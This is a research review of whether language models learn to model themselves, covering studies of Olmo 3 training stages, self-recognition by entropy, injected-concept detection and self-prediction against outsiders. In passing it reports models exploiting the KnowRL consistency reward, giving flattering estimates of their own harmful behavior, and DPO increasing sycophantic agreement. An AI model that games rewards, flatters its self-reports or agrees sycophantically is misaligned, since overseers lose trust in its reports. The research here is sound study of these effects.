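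Bush and colleagues then tested whether these internal plans affected the agent's moves. They built levels with a short and a long route to the solution, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the agent's activations along the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route, and used random directions of similar size for comparison.

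| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe directions | Agent's route: random | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe directions did much better on average than random directions in every comparison, though the results for random directions varied widely. When the agent had to stand still for five steps before playing, its plans matched its later moves more closely. During training, the plans became readable at about the same time as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time to compute.

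These plans meet the working definition of a self-model because they contain information about the agent's own future behavior and affect what it does. Training on reward alone can evidently lead a network to learn such information, even though the update doesn't explicitly require it. But the plans describe where the agent will go, not how reliable it is at anything. Moves in Sokoban always have the expected effect, and a perfect player could use the same kind of plan. The agent's grid-shaped memory and repeated computation at each step may also have made planning easier to learn. Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in another kind of network and another game, but leave open whether agents in general would learn to plan.

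### Changing an ability and watching the choices

An experiment could distinguish habits from an estimate of reliability by training one of the model's skills and checking whether its choices shift on tasks left out of that training. In the example, researchers would train the model on long division alone, with no choice of method, until its success rate rose from 40 to 90 percent. They would then test it on the original four types of problem and several new ones. If the model relies on a table of habits or an aversion to division, it should keep using the longer method on the original types. If it relies on an up-to-date estimate, it should switch to division wherever the longer method works less than 90 percent of the time, but not on a type where the longer method works 97 percent of the time.

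Practice could also make the model use division more often simply because division has become familiar. To rule this out, researchers could give another copy the same amount of practice with subtly wrong answers, so that its success rate with division fell from 40 to 10 percent. On the type of problem where the longer method works 20 percent of the time, familiarity would make this copy choose division more often, while an accurate estimate of its own success rate would make it choose division less often. A representation of how hard the problems are in general could not explain a shift away from division, because the problems would not have changed. Researchers would need to record the model's first choice of method, before it writes any division, because a model that tries division and notices an error might switch without having predicted the failure.

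If the choices did not shift, the model might still have an estimate that was out of date. Researchers could then reward the choice of method on only one type of problem. If the model had learned a separate habit for each type, its choices would change only on that type. An aversion shared across types would weaken everywhere, including where the longer method works 97 percent of the time. A corrected estimate would leave the choice there unchanged.

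To find out whether on-policy training produced any such estimate, researchers would have to run the same tests on the model from before reinforcement learning and on a copy of that earlier model finetuned to imitate the trained model's successful attempts.

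## Whether self-recognition comes from on-policy training or from post-training in general

Some developers release a checkpoint of their model after each stage of training, so outsiders can run the same test before and after reinforcement learning. Two papers from 2026 did this with versions of Olmo 3. G. and Lindsey tested whether a model reacts differently to its own text than to other models' text, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether a model notices when researchers alter its activations. Both abilities appeared before the on-policy stage, so a model apparently does not have to train on its own outputs to acquire them. Neither paper looked for an estimate of reliability.

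### Lower entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey measure recognition without asking the model anything. They feed it a text and record, at each position, the entropy of its prediction for the next token:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here p_v is the probability of token v, and entropy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model that gives one token 99 percent and another 1 percent has an entropy of 0.06 nats. Splitting the probability evenly over four tokens gives 1.39 nats. The researchers expected a model to be more certain about what comes next when producing its own response than when predicting somebody else's.

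The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own replies and 1.74 on web pages. But web pages differ from chat replies in many ways, so a fairer comparison used five chat models' answers to the same 20 open-ended questions, such as how vaccines work or what causes earthquakes. Llama read all the answers, and its entropy was clearly lowest on its own, whether the answers appeared in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn or without any chat formatting, though the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The pretrained version of Llama read the same texts and had nearly the same entropy on all of them.

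To check whether Llama's answers were simply easier to predict, G. and Lindsey had each of the five models read every other model's answers. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's had been the easiest for every model to predict, the other four would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's. The pattern also held when all five models wrote as a pirate or as a scientist.

The effect grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. A difference of 0.4 nats corresponds to having 1.5 times as many equally likely next tokens. G. and Lindsey summarize their results as entropy 3 to 4 times lower on-policy than off-policy, across model families and sizes. That ratio can't describe the comparison between models at the smallest size, where there was almost no gap, so it probably also reflects the difference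 between assistant replies and other kinds of text.

### The stages of Olmo 3

G. and Lindsey then tested four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Each read its own answers and those of the five other models:

| Checkpoint | Entropy on own text, in the assistant's turn | Entropy on own text, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | About the same as on others' text | About the same |
| After SFT | Lower | Higher |
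| After DPO | Lower | Lower |
| After RLVR | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a much wider margin |

After SFT, the effect depends on the label that marks the assistant's turn. DPO extends it to text without that label. RLVR strengthens it everywhere, though G. and Lindsey call the change modest. They conclude that a model can recognize on-policy text without on-policy training.

The DPO stage was largely off-policy. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the stage used 125,000 pairs of responses from a large and a very small Qwen model, another 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, and 10,000 from longer conversations. Nearly half the pairs therefore contained no responses from Olmo.

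The comparison is weaker evidence about what RLVR can do. The order of the stages was fixed, so RLVR acted on a model that already had the effect, and nobody knows what it would have done straight after SFT. Each checkpoint also read answers it had newly generated itself. If those answers became more predictable from one stage to the next, the gap could have widened without any improvement in recognition.

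### Surprise and planned topics

Part of the effect arises simply because a model's own text usually has lower average surprise under that model than text from elsewhere. The surprise of a token is S = −log P, where P is the probability that the model gave it beforehand. When a model samples its own text, the average surprise equals the entropy. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent. The entropy is 0.33 nats, which is also the average surprise if the model picks the word. If another writer picks each word half the time, the average surprise is 1.20 nats.

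To measure what surprise does, G. and Lindsey added tokens of varying probability to the same context and recorded how the entropy of the next prediction changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope a was similar for the chat model, both in conversations and on web pages, and for the pretrained model on web pages. So even a pretrained model becomes less certain after an unexpected token and more certain after an expected one. The constant β was near zero on web pages but strongly negative in conversations, where the chat model became more certain even after a token exactly as surprising as usual. However, the chat measurements came from the very start of the reply, where a single word can determine much of what follows.

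They also found a signal for surprise in the chat model's activations. Increasing it raised the entropy of the output and decreasing it lowered the entropy, whereas altering the signal for entropy had almost no effect. They suggest that post-training may set off a cascade in which the model becomes more confident in assistant replies, so its own replies contain fewer surprises, which makes it more confident still.

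A surprise signal compares the text with what the model would have predicted. It carries some information about the model's behavior and affects that behavior, so it barely meets the working definition of a self-model. But it doesn't need to represent who wrote the text, and the pretrained model responds to surprise in much the same way.

The chat model's plans also affect its entropy. G. and Lindsey gave it eight vague requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 answers to each. For each request, it settled on one topic far more often than the pretrained model did. They then used a prefill, which is text that someone else places at the start of the response. After the prefill "Haggis is", the rest of the answer had higher entropy when the request was vague than when it asked for a description of haggis. All eight cases showed this pattern,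 even though the model itself had written the prefills in answer to the specific requests. The pretrained model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because a named topic narrows down an open question. G. and Lindsey infer that the chat model commits to a topic before it writes the first token, and that a prefill on another topic conflicts with this plan.

These results bear on the problem Ortega and colleagues described, in which an imitator mistakes its own guesses for an expert's statements. A model that can tell its own words from someone else's could avoid this mistake. Lower entropy does not mean that it does, because a model that took its guesses for facts would also become more certain as it went on.

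### Saying who wrote a text

A model can react to its own text without being able to say that it wrote it. G. and Lindsey told Llama that someone might have written the start of its answer (a prefill), then asked it to answer a question and judge whether this had happened. As a language model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the vague request with those for the matching specific one, so that the stored plan agreed with the prefill. In the five topics where Llama reliably noticed a prefill, this lowered the probability it gave to the verdict "prefilled" from between 56 and 99 percent to below 1 percent in four topics and 16 percent in the other.

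The replacement worked even when made after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. Llama evidently compares the answer with the stored plan only when it reports whether the answer was prefilled. The part of the change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. Llama therefore uses different mechanisms to lower its entropy on its own text and to report a prefill.

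*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. When a prefill made the model answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", the model normally called the answer an accident. If the experimenter added the activation pattern for "bread" before the point where the word appeared, the model often said the answer was intentional. Adding the pattern after that point did not have this effect.

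Noticing inserted text and reacting to it are also largely separate in newer models. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preference, for example for blockbuster games over indie games. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions as foreign, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned text it had written. But it often returned to its usual preference without reporting an insertion. Across models, the correlation between reporting an insertion and returning to the usual preference was 0.08. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether a model called the text foreign, while an unfamiliar preference mainly affected whether the model returned to its usual one.

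Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that several chat models could recognize their own summaries without being trained to. Later that year, Ackerman and Nina Panickssery compared a chat model with its pretrained version in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*. They showed each model one text at a time and asked whether it had written it. The chat model told its own texts from human ones 52 to 66 percent of the time across four datasets, while the pretrained model stayed at chance, about 50 percent. The chat model's judgments had little to do with how predictable it found the text. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that it learned what its writing looks like by seeing its own outputs in post-training.

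That explanation would favor on-policy training, but the experiment compared only the first and last versions of the model, so any stage in between could be responsible. The knowledge also may not be specific to this model. When the model was shown pairs of texts trimmed to the same length, it could still pick its own over a human's but largely could not pick it over another chat model's. Ackerman and Panickssery also found a direction in the model's activations that affects whether it claims to have written a text. Removing that direction reduced the share of texts it claimed from about half to under 30 percent. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, as chat models' replies tend to be.

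When there are more candidate authors, models mostly fail at explicit recognition. In *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), ten chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, tried to name which of the ten had written each text. The models were right about 10 to 11 percent of the time, and guessing would give 10 percent. In the set of longer texts, 97.7 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those models had written only 40 percent of the texts. Some failures may reflect reluctance, since GPT-5 reasoned in one case that it should not claim authorship without being certain. Even so, post-training does not guarantee that a model can pick out its own text when asked.

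### Detecting an injected concept

*Emergent Introspective Awareness* introduced a different test, which asks about the model's activations instead of its text. To get an activation pattern for a word such as "bread", the experimenter records the activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The result is a vector v, which the experimenter adds to the activations h at one layer while the model answers a question:

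$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Researchers tell the model that they inject a thought on half the trials, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. The number α sets the strength of the injection. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. None of the pretrained models tested detected injected thoughts more often than it raised false alarms.

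*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* looked for the training stage that produces the ability to detect injections. It scores a model by the percentage of injections it detects minus the percentage of false alarms, so a model that answers at random gets zero. The pretrained version of Olmo 3.1 32B often reported injections that had not happened. The SFT checkpoint scored −11.5, possibly because the judge counts garbled answers as failures to detect, so a model that usually answers yes loses points whenever an injection garbles its answer. The DPO checkpoint had almost no false alarms and scored +9.8.

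To find out what about DPO mattered, the team went back to the SFT checkpoint and trained it in several ways on the same 5,000 preference pairs, using small adapters:

| Training from the SFT checkpoint | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two responses | +14.3 |
| DPO without the frozen reference model | +12.8 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected labels shuffled | +0.6 |
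| SFT on the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| SFT on the preferred responses, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 |
| SFT on the rejected responses | −16.2 |
| DPO with the labels reversed | −21.8 |

SFT on the preferred responses barely changed the score, so good examples were not enough. Two losses that contrast good and bad responses worked about equally well, and shuffling the labels removed nearly all of the benefit. Applying DPO directly to the pretrained model, without any SFT, also produced a positive score of +8.4. Leaving out any single category of data, such as mathematics, code or safety, still gave a positive score.

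The tables of training conditions omit the final Olmo checkpoint, which had also been through reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much that stage added. In another experiment, described in an appendix, the team started with five finished models, including Olmo 3.1, and used DPO to train them to affirm having internal states they would normally deny. Training them to affirm some functional counterpart to human feelings improved detection in all five at moderate injection strength, with few false alarms. Olmo improved least, but its improvement shows that reinforcement learning had not brought out everything the model could report.

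Other training stages may matter more for Gemma 3 27B. The pretrained model scored at most +4.6 after the team's own DPO, while Google's finished version scored +38.2. The paper suggests that Google's training included other stages or data, which could include on-policy training.

Two other interventions suggest that the finished Gemma can detect more than it normally reports. When the team removed the direction in the model's activations responsible for refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. They also added a single vector to the activations on every trial, and trained it on correct answers about whether an injection had happened. On 100 concepts that had not appeared in training, detection rose by 75 percentage points, the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 55, and false alarms stayed at zero. Training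 on correct answers about the model's own state can therefore improve detection without any contrast between responses, but ordinary SFT data contains no such answers.

The team traced detection in Gemma to two groups of internal features. One group makes "no" the default answer. The other responds to many kinds of injections and switches off that default. This mechanism was much weaker in the pretrained model, so post-training seems to have built some of it, as well as changing how readily the model says yes.

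### What the detections measure

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that the test cannot distinguish awareness of an altered internal state from a general sense that something is unusual. The paper added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When the models could also answer that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. The paper concludes that passing the original test does not prove introspection, but it does not conclude that models lack it.

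*Emergent Introspective Awareness* had found that injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, which ruled out a general bias toward answering yes. That control does not answer the objection by Singh and colleagues, because a model could detect something unusual and report it only when a question prompts it to.

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found another difficulty in comparing training stages. They altered a Qwen model's activations during an earlier turn, stopped, and then asked the model about the change. The alteration raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the alteration raised it from 0.8 to 39.9 percent. Even without the document, a clear signal appeared in the later layers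 and faded just before the output. Wrongly telling the model that researchers had changed its weights, not its activations, barely changed the results, so the model seems unable to identify the kind of change it has detected.

A training stage could therefore raise the score by making a model more likely to report a signal it already had. Olmo's scores alone don't show whether this happened or the model gained a new ability to detect changes. Studying internal features might show which, but that work was mostly done on Gemma.

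### Contrast between good and bad answers

Both effects count against the simplest version of the on-policy argument, in which a model learns to recognize itself because it trains on its own outputs. SFT and DPO were enough to produce the effect on entropy, and DPO on other models' responses was enough to make Olmo detect injected concepts. The two papers' results differ for SFT, which produced the entropy effect in the assistant's turn but not the detection of injected concepts.

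The experiments on injected concepts suggest that the contrast between better and worse responses matters more than who wrote them. Reinforcement learning supplies such a contrast as well. At the first DPO update, the parameters move in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta\big[\,\ell(y_c) - \ell(y_r)\,\big], \qquad \ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where y_c is the preferred response and y_r the rejected one. If GRPO samples two answers to a prompt and only one is correct, their advantages are +1 and −1, and the update has the same form, with the correct answer in place of y_c and the wrong one in place of y_r. This makes it plausible that reinforcement learning could produce the same effects as DPO, and for the same reason. That is an inference from the equations, and neither paper tested it.

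The kind of contrast may matter too. RLVR contrasts only right and wrong answers, while responses from a large and a very small Qwen model also differ in style, detail and coherence. *Olmo 3* (2025), the model's development report, says that using better models to write the responses at first brought no improvement, probably because the preferred and rejected responses had become too similar. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) found that the correctness of the responses made little difference to a model trained with DPO on mathematics. The model scored 57.3 percent when the preferred answer was right and the rejected one wrong, 57.1 when both were wrong, and 56.6 when the preferred answer was wrong and the rejected one right. If Olmo learned to detect injections from differences in style or coherence, rewarding correct answers might not teach it to detect them.

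DPO can also have unintended effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data* reports that DPO more than doubled how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrongly agreed with users, and that the behavior persisted through RLVR. Self-recognition could likewise be a side effect that doesn't improve the model's training score.

G. and Lindsey say that on-policy training might still produce a qualitatively different form of recognition from the one they measured. Their prompts were simple questions, and they did not test models working as agents, where the model's own text alternates with files and program output. Under the argument from acting on one's own outputs, the benefit should be greatest in agentic work.

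### Varying only the source of the outputs

No published comparison of training stages isolates the effect of training a model on its own outputs. Between Olmo's DPO and RLVR stages, the prompts, the loss, the kind of feedback and the source of the text all changed. A direct test would keep the prompts, rewards and amount of computation the same and vary only whether the model trains on its own answers or on answers from another source.

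One obstacle is that the policy gradient assumes the current model wrote the text. If another model wrote it, researchers can correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, but this ratio becomes extreme over long texts. If one model gives every token just 1 percent more probability than the other, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. A loss on pairs of answers, such as DPO's, doesn't need this correction.

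Researchers could start with two models of similar ability, both after SFT. Each model would answer the same problems, and an automatic check would select one right and one wrong answer per problem. One copy of each model would train on its own pairs and another copy on the other model's pairs. Every few updates, the copies training on their own answers would write new ones for themselves and for the copies training on the other model's answers. Every pair would then be on-policy for one copy and off-policy for another, so differences in text quality would largely cancel out. Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison between DPO on fixed data and DPO on new responses, but they measured correct answers and errors, not self-recognition.

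If the contrast between right and wrong answers is what matters, all four copies should improve about equally at recognizing their own text and detecting injected concepts. If the source of the answers matters, the copies that trained on their own answers should improve more. Another copy could train on its own answers with shuffled labels, to test whether exposure to its own text is enough. G. and Lindsey cite evidence that the limits PPO and GRPO place on each update can lower entropy even when the rewards are random. Researchers who use either method would therefore have to compare a copy's entropy on its own text with its entropy on other models' text.

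The same copies could also take the test with long division. The theoretical argument for on-policy training mainly concerns a model's knowledge of how well it can carry out the next step, which is different from recognizing its own text.

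## Whether trained models predict their own behavior better than outsiders can

A model choosing between two methods would benefit from knowing what it would do after starting each one. Researchers can test for this by asking a model how it would respond to a prompt, then giving it the prompt and comparing its response with the prediction. But accurate predictions alone do not show self-knowledge. A model that completes number sequences with an even number 80 percent of the time can score 80 percent by always predicting "even". A model can also predict its responses well by knowing how language models usually behave, or by knowing the answer to a question that nearly every model gets right.

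The usual control is an outsider, a second model that predicts the first one's behavior from the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues that a model with access to its own internal state should do better than another model that sees only the same text. The control can also be a simple statistic, such as the average behavior of other models.

### Two models trained on the same answers

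In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about its own responses to various prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. The questions never asked for the whole response, because the model could then ignore the question and just respond to the prompt. It had to answer without written reasoning. The correct answers came from running the model on each prompt. The team then trained GPT-4o on equivalent data about the finetuned Llama and tested both models on six datasets left out of training.

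Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5 percent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 percent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 percent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama leveled off at about 35 percent after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. For GPT-3.5, however, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

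The training labels gave only each model's most likely answer, but Llama's predictions also came to reflect how often it gave each answer. On one dataset, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities was 23.0 points for the untrained model, 21.3 for the outsider and 8.7 for the self-trained Llama.

In another test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behavior and finetuned it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses. The new training changed its behavior on other prompts too, but included no questions about that behavior. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent of the time. If it had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions should have matched the old behavior more often. This test did not compare the model's predictions with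 an outsider's.

The models' ability to predict their own behavior was limited. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect biases in their own answers. Self-prediction training also did not consistently improve their performance on most other tests of self-knowledge, including one in which copies of a model had to coordinate.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second character of its response may internally compute the first word and then read off the character. That would explain why a model's predictions change when its behavior changes, and why they fail for a story whose hero appears only after many words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites a related objection by Song and colleagues, who argue that models predict similar models better and that every model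 is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain.

On either account, a model has an advantage over outsiders simply because it has its own weights. Finetuning may just teach it to use that advantage when asked. So a model's ability to predict its own behavior better than an outsider can does not imply that earlier training put any pressure on it to learn about itself.

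### Other comparisons with outsiders

Some models also predict their own behavior better than outsiders do without being trained to. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave models four kinds of task, such as predicting a particular word of their next response or working out which of five similar questions had produced a response. On average, each model did better on tasks about its own behavior than other models did. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested models' explanations of their behavior. Separate models predicted a model's behavior more accurately from its own explanations than from explanations by models of other families, even when those models were stronger. Seeing its own reasoning may have helped a model explain itself, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, also showed the advantage.

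Naphade and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its eventual choices than the answers it gave when asked to choose immediately. That might be foresight, but asking for a prediction might also make the model consider the dilemma more broadly. In a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, they found that asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this led to a more careful analysis.

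The advantage disappeared for questions about what causes a model's behavior. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for odd behavior in models' responses and test possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated a random-number function's range in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

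They trained models to predict whether such edits would change their behavior, and the models improved on new cases and on a different kind of prompt. Then they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The outcome of an edit may depend on hundreds of tokens the model has yet to write, which would make it much harder to simulate than the second character of a response.

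### Descriptions that fit any model

*Strangers to Themselves* asks about tendencies across many situations, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. It covers nine sets of behavioral tests and nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. Each test set has many conditions, for example one for each exam subject, and researchers measured how often the behavior occurred in each. They then correlated these rates with several kinds of prediction:

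| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

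The method in the last row predicts best, even though it doesn't query the model being predicted. When models predicted from the exact questions, their predictions fitted other models' behavior (correlation 0.25) almost as well as their own (0.27). Showing a model its own past results raised the correlation to 0.19, but a separate model given the same results reached 0.28.

The one reliable effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. When a high rate of the behavior would be harmful, models given only a description of the situation estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general.

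These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing specific to know. The paper estimates the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

$$1-\left(\frac{r}{c}\right)^2$$

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and other models' average rates, and c is the highest correlation that the noise in the measurements allows. With r at 0.6 and c at 0.9, the share would be 56 percent. The actual estimates range from about 4 percent for accuracy by exam subject to about 97 percent for tests of whether agents follow company policy. In the agent tests, though, the models saw only the start of each task, so their poor predictions may partly reflect how hard it is to forecast a long interaction.

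This paper's results probably differ from the earlier ones because the models had to predict different things. A model can work out its next word while answering a question about that word. But to estimate how often it gives in to users across a subject, it would have to combine many possible conversations, which no single pass through the network does. *Strangers to Themselves* offers this explanation as a hypothesis.

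### Finetuning that changes what the model predicts

In the same paper, researchers finetuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models had to predict how often they would answer "yes" to groups of questions. The researchers then scored them on how much more often a model endorses a behavior when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. This gap differs more between models than the raw rate of "yes" answers does. A model that endorses a behavior 80 percent of the time in the first case and 60 percent in the second has a gap of 20 points.

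Finetuning changed the models' behavior as well as their predictions, so the researchers measured the behavior again:

| Model | Before finetuning | After, against its new behavior | After, against its old behavior | Average change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
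| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

The first three columns of numbers are correlations between predicted and measured gaps. All four models improved, but Qwen's predictions fit its old behavior better than its new behavior. The paper says that Llama, whose behavior changed most, also partly described its old behavior, but in the published figures its predictions fit the new behavior better. If the figures are right, Llama's predictions followed the change in its behavior, as GPT-4o's did in Binder and colleagues' study. If the columns for old and new behavior are swapped for Llama, it is the clearest case of a model describing its old behavior.

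Finetuning can also make a model easier for anyone to predict. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-description and its behavior rose by 0.41. The correlation between its behavior and other models' average behavior also rose, by 0.12, so Gemma had become more typical. The researchers subtract the 0.12 and credit only the remaining 0.29 to self-knowledge. For Llama, the same calculation leaves 0.09 of a gain of 0.22.

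They also repeated Binder and colleagues' training, which used questions about single responses. Llama's accuracy on these questions rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but the average correlation for its descriptions of its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. On the demographic bias test, Llama's entire gain disappeared once the researchers subtracted the part that came from more typical behavior. Learning to predict single responses evidently does not teach a model how it behaves in general.

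### Rewards for judgments about oneself

All this finetuning was supervised, but reinforcement learning can also target self-knowledge directly. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, had a model invent tasks it considered feasible or infeasible for itself, then judge each task eight times. The reward was the share of judgments that agreed with the majority:

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i=\text{majority}\right]$$

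Here x is the task and y_i is one judgment, either "feasible" or "infeasible". If the model calls a task feasible all eight times, the reward is 1, even if it would fail the task every time. If it can do a task about half the time and its judgments split evenly, the reward is 0.5, the lowest possible. The reward therefore favors tasks that the model judges consistently, whether or not its judgments are correct, and the model never has to attempt the tasks.

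Kale and Dhami noticed that the models had started to exploit the reward with very simple or very complex tasks and with certain keywords. They added filters, for example to remove tasks that mention images or video, because a text-only model can easily recognize those tasks as infeasible.

The reported relative gains are as high as 28 percent in accuracy and 12 percent in F1, a score that combines the share of relevant cases a model finds with the share of its flagged cases that are relevant. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 33.6 to 43.0 percent and F1 from 56.1 to 63.1. Accuracy here measures how often a model's later judgments match the label it intended when it created the task, so it too is a form of consistency. F1 was measured on an outside dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, whose labels describe the questions in general rather than what this particular model can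 answer. The results show more consistent judgments and some improvement at spotting unanswerable questions, but they don't establish that the models judge their own limits better.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) used a reward that does depend on accuracy. A model had to predict, for instance, whether an edited prompt would change its answer. It earned 1 point if the prediction matched its measured behavior and 0.5 points for using the required format. The behavior was usually measured before training. This saves computation, but if training changes the model's behavior much, it could reward the model for describing its old behavior. The team considered the changes small enough to make the approximation reasonable.

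Even strong models sometimes mispredicted their own behavior. When the team added a misleading statement to a school mathematics problem, GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in 9 of 10 attempts and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all 10, though both had predicted that their answers would stay the same. Reinforcement learning improved self-prediction overall in three families of open models, and some of the improvement transferred to kinds of question left out of training. But comparisons between models gave no consistent evidence that the improvement came from the models' access to their own decision processes. So even when the reward depends directly on accurate self-prediction, a model may earn it by learning how models in general respond to edited prompts.

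### Self-prediction before and after reinforcement learning

An older study, *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024), came closer to testing the effects of ordinary post-training. It compared pretrained models with versions that had been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The RLHF models were worse at predicting human text, even after more training on that text, but better at predicting their own. On their own text, they gave their top choice for the next token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The pretrained models stayed well below 0.7, both on their own text and on human text.

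Li and colleagues also sampled 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. In the later versions, the most common ten-word sequence for each prompt appeared in about 60 percent of its responses on average. Repeated passages often came in the same order, with more varied text between them. The researchers interpret these passages as an implicit outline that lets a model write toward points it can reliably predict it will reach. They argue that any successful agent may need to make its own future predictable in this way and become somewhat worse at predicting others as a result.

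This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because text with a fixed outline is easier for other models to predict too. Li and colleagues trained probes on the models' activations to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one. Probes on the pretrained model predicted the finished model's text better than probes on the finished model predicted the pretrained model's text. The study compared only pretrained and finished models, so it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. No later study seems to have traced the fixed passages through the stages of training.

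Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. During training, the model was rewarded for writing recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. The share of dishes for which it chose none of the five rose from 4 to 92 percent. When asked which of a traditional chef's ingredients it would avoid, it named 0.48 of the five on average before training and 0.07 afterwards. A copy that learned the same habit through supervised finetuning named 0.16.

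The untrained model had no rule against these ingredients to report, so the drop from 0.48 doesn't mean that the model lost self-knowledge. The low score after training shows that the model failed to describe a habit, but the reward had also trained it to avoid the words that a correct description requires. When asked what a professional chef would use, it mentioned at least one of the five ingredients for 14 percent of dishes, down from 93 percent.

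Agarwal then rewarded the model for avoiding the ingredients when asked what it would use and including them when asked what a chef would use. After training, the model included them in almost every case. Telling the two questions apart would have earned a higher reward, but training a small adapter on 300 dishes did not teach the model to do so.

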